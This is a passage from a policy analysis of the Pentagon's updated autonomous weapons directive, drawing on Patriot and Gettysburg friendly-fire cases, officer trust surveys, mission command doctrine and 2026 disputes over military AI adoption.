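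Of the directive's requirements, the one on interfaces would most clearly have mattered in 2003. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the effect of an order to bring Patriot's launchers to ready depended on a mode setting in another vehicle. The directive requires displays to make clear which actions the operators must take and which the system will take. A console that met this standard could have warned the officer that his order would launch a missile.

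Testing has a less certain effect on crews. The directive calls for enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, but the officials who approve the weapon could have that confidence while its crews knew nothing about its failures. Patriot's training courses never covered the misclassifications found in its tests. A service that repeated this omission today would breach the directive, which requires training to cover a weapon's limitations. However, it doesn't say how test results should reach instructors, so the breach might go unnoticed.

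Certification can also be weak evidence of readiness. The Navy had certified the people on the cruiser Gettysburg and in the rest of the carrier's group before the ship fired at two friendly jets.

A standing order can forbid an operator from switching off a function even when the procedure for doing so is clear.

### From "positive human control" to "appropriate levels"

Hawley judged that the older requirement for "positive human control" did little to change air-defence practice, because officials considered it met if anyone was sitting at the console.

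"Appropriate levels of human judgment" also has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. This is sensible, since a crew facing a missile attack can't deliberate for as long as a drone crew watching a parked truck. But a vague standard also lets officials accept very little human judgment. The directive's more specific requirements are more likely to change practice because an inspector can check them, for example by asking a crew what the weapon will do next in each mode.

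The directive's strictest safeguard, review by senior officials, does not cover the kind of weapon that has caused most of the problems. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against fast or massed attacks and target objects instead of people. The exemption appears to cover Patriot and Aegis in their usual roles. It is understandable, because such attacks leave little time for human decisions, and the requirements for testing, training and interfaces still apply. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had needed the senior review.

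Some officials describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require this and sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets without an operator. The official may have been describing practice, since Just Security found no reports of American forces deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon. But a soldier who hears that a human is always in the loop may assume that someone else has made a check that the rules do not guarantee.

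With some weapons, whether a human makes the decision to attack depends largely on procedure. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The chief executive of its maker, Anduril, said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether it should attack. Such procedures can change, as when the Army made Patriot's automatic mode the default. Commanders would find it harder to change the procedure for an offensive drone, because the directive forbids them to operate a weapon outside the exempt categories without senior approval.

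Even when a human explicitly decides to attack, the machine may still have a lot to decide. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a formation of tanks. Just Security asks what should happen if a drone swarm is sent to attack a formation but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The officer approved an attack on the formation, but the drones would now have to work out which tanks had belonged to it. An officer who doesn't know which decisions she has left to the drones can't judge how far to trust them.

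### What officers and cadets told Lushenko

Paul Lushenko's surveys provide some evidence on whether oversight matters to the people who would use such weapons. His October 2023 survey of officers at two war colleges was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varied the features in each description. According to the Modern War Institute, he varied nine features, covering how the military used a system, for what outcomes and with what oversight.

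With this design, the researcher can compare the average rating of all the supervised systems with that of all the unsupervised ones, without testing every combination of features. The other features should be roughly balanced between the two groups. For example, averages of 3.4 and 2.9 on a five-point scale would mean that supervision added half a point of trust.

About 100 officers rating nine descriptions each would give about 900 ratings. If ratings typically varied by 1.2 points, the margin of error for an effect like this would be about 0.16 points, small enough to detect a moderate effect among officers as a whole. In a test of whether supervision mattered more to 20 pilots than to 20 infantry officers, the margin would be about half a point, as large as the effect.

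*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examines trust in AI used for strategic-level decisions. Its survey took place at the same two colleges in the same month, so it probably involved the same officers and should not count as a second sample. The cadets Lushenko surveyed a month later were a separate group.

The officers trusted supervised weapons more, but they had only read in a survey that the weapons were supervised. The Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were also supervising their system. If officers trust any weapon described as supervised, a policy that guarantees nominal supervision could raise their trust without making the weapon safer. An experiment could test this by telling some officers only that a person supervises the weapon, and telling others that this person has ten seconds to decide and sees only the system's own label for the target. If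 both groups trusted the weapon equally, they would be responding more to the word "supervised" than to the quality of the supervision.

Trust also differs from support. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve systems they do not trust, and considers this a serious problem. It may not always be one. For example, an officer could support buying a drone because the enemy has something similar, but insist on close supervision because she doubts it. The danger is greater when one person approves the system and another has to rely on it. War college students are mostly senior officers, who are more likely to authorise a weapon than to operate it. A lieutenant who operates it may know that it was approved without knowing that the officers who approved it had doubts.

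Neither trust nor support tells us how much an officer would use the weapon, since orders may decide that.

### Mission command and machines

The Australian paper *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) questions whether armed forces should aim for human control. It argues that "control" assumes a person managing a fairly simple machine in detail, whereas people will increasingly command machines instead. It draws on mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates decide how to carry it out. This requires commanders and subordinates to trust each other. Australian doctrine describes mutual trust as the result of shared confidence across an organisation, and makes it depend on competence at the assigned task.

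Competence applies to machines fairly well. A commander who has watched a lieutenant lead ten patrols knows what the lieutenant does well, and can learn similar things about a drone from its test results. Tying trust to a task also resembles Lee and See's functional specificity, since a drone may find vehicles well but identify them badly. However, a software update can change a drone's behaviour overnight and make its test record out of date. The American directive therefore requires more tests after changes, but crews would also need to know what had changed.

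Shared intent is harder. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to guard a bridge until a convoy crosses it. If the convoy takes another road, she will realise she no longer has a reason to stay. A machine that has only coordinates, a time limit and a list of permitted targets will keep guarding the bridge. The directive requires a weapon to stop or ask for more input if it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended. That safeguard enforces the limits of an order but doesn't help the machine understand the order's purpose. Hepworth and colleagues accept that some principles of mission command apply to machines only in certain contexts.

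The lieutenant is also accountable for her actions, whereas someone else must answer for a machine's mistakes. A commander might therefore reasonably want more evidence before delegating to a machine than to her.

Delegation can fail between people too. The captain of the Gettysburg was free to act on his own judgement, but his ship had spent too little time with the carrier's group to develop the shared understanding that this freedom requires.

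### Options that never reach the commander

Rules about delegation determine who may make a decision, but they are less useful if software has already removed most of the choices. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that this problem differs from automation bias. An officer with automation bias sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the officer sees only the recommended target.

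Suppose an enemy headquarters is in one of three buildings, and software puts the chances at 40%, 35% and 25%. A commander who sees all three figures will realise the evidence is weak and may decide to wait. If the software highlights only the first building, she could follow every rule about who may authorise a strike and still have a 60% chance of hitting the wrong one. Scepticism would help her only if it led her to ask about the software's other candidates.

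Software that filters information for commanders may give no sign that it has left anything out. The problem is not entirely new, because commanders have always depended on staff officers to filter information. But a commander can ask a staff officer what he left out, and over several months she will learn how good his summaries are.

Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. A system monitoring hotel cameras gave low priority to footage of a man leaving by a side exit in a simple disguise. Another sensor later suggested that the man had left, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his walk. Talbert presents this as an illustration, not as proof. It differs slightly from the problem he describes because the software ranked the footage lower but did not delete it, so the analyst could still recover it once there was a reason to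 look.

Talbert recommends that different people find targets and authorise strikes, and that software hide its confidence score until an analyst has recorded an initial judgement. He also wants whoever authorises a strike to give the reason in one sentence. These measures could reduce automation bias, but they would not restore an option the software had left out. His more relevant proposal is for doctrine to specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations or its own uncertainty. He would relax some safeguards for missile defence, where a delay of a few seconds can be fatal. Even in slower operations, only so many alternatives would be useful, since a commander who had to read ten for every strike might start approving the first.

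The directive does little about this problem. A weapon can find, rank and suggest targets and still count as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator decides which to engage. A weapon that shows its operator a single highlighted building and a button marked "approve" could meet that definition, and it would not need senior review. The directive does require data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, which would help an investigator find out afterwards what the software had left out.

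It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover separate planning software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software-run process of finding and attacking a target as a weapon system in its own right. Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, already covers AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers who are accountable for the responsible use of AI. A British analyst who suspected that software was hiding options should therefore be able to find out whose job it was to deal with the problem.

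### Pressure to adopt AI in 2026

The White House memorandum that ordered the directive's update also instructed national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. But it requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and it gave officials 120 days to produce standard testing methods and a training curriculum that covers the technology's limitations. Officials under pressure may still concentrate on the delivery date, because it is easier to show that a system arrived on time than that its users know when to doubt it.

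Annual reviews of the directive could keep its rules closer to how the latest systems behave, but they could also confuse people. Someone in a three-year posting might work under three versions and remember the first one best.

In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops. He doubted that the 90-day deadline allowed enough time to analyse the risks and was concerned that enemies could manipulate systems the military had fielded in a hurry.

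The Pentagon has also tried to remove restrictions set by its suppliers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to allow the model to be used for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using such a model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute probably didn't directly change any crew's procedures.

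A supplier's ban nevertheless works much like a formal rule. Without it, only the law and the military's own policies restrain commanders. Amodei's statement is also evidence about reliability from someone who knows the product, although users may discount it because he made it during a contract dispute. The June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This could make suppliers more reluctant to restrict how the military uses their products, even when they have technical reasons to.

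The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for how personnel use these systems. That responsibility gives operators a reason to check a machine's output. But superiors who also reward rapid adoption may mistake careful checking for resistance.

In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the services' adoption of uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of October 2027 for the command to begin operating and a deadline of 4 December for directing the services on career fields in robotics.

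These career fields could help calibrate trust more than another definition of human judgement would. American Patriot officers often moved on before they became proficient, but someone who spent ten years with robotic weapons would have time to learn where the weapons fail. However, if promotion in these fields depended on the machines' success, the people who knew most about the failures would have a reason not to report them.
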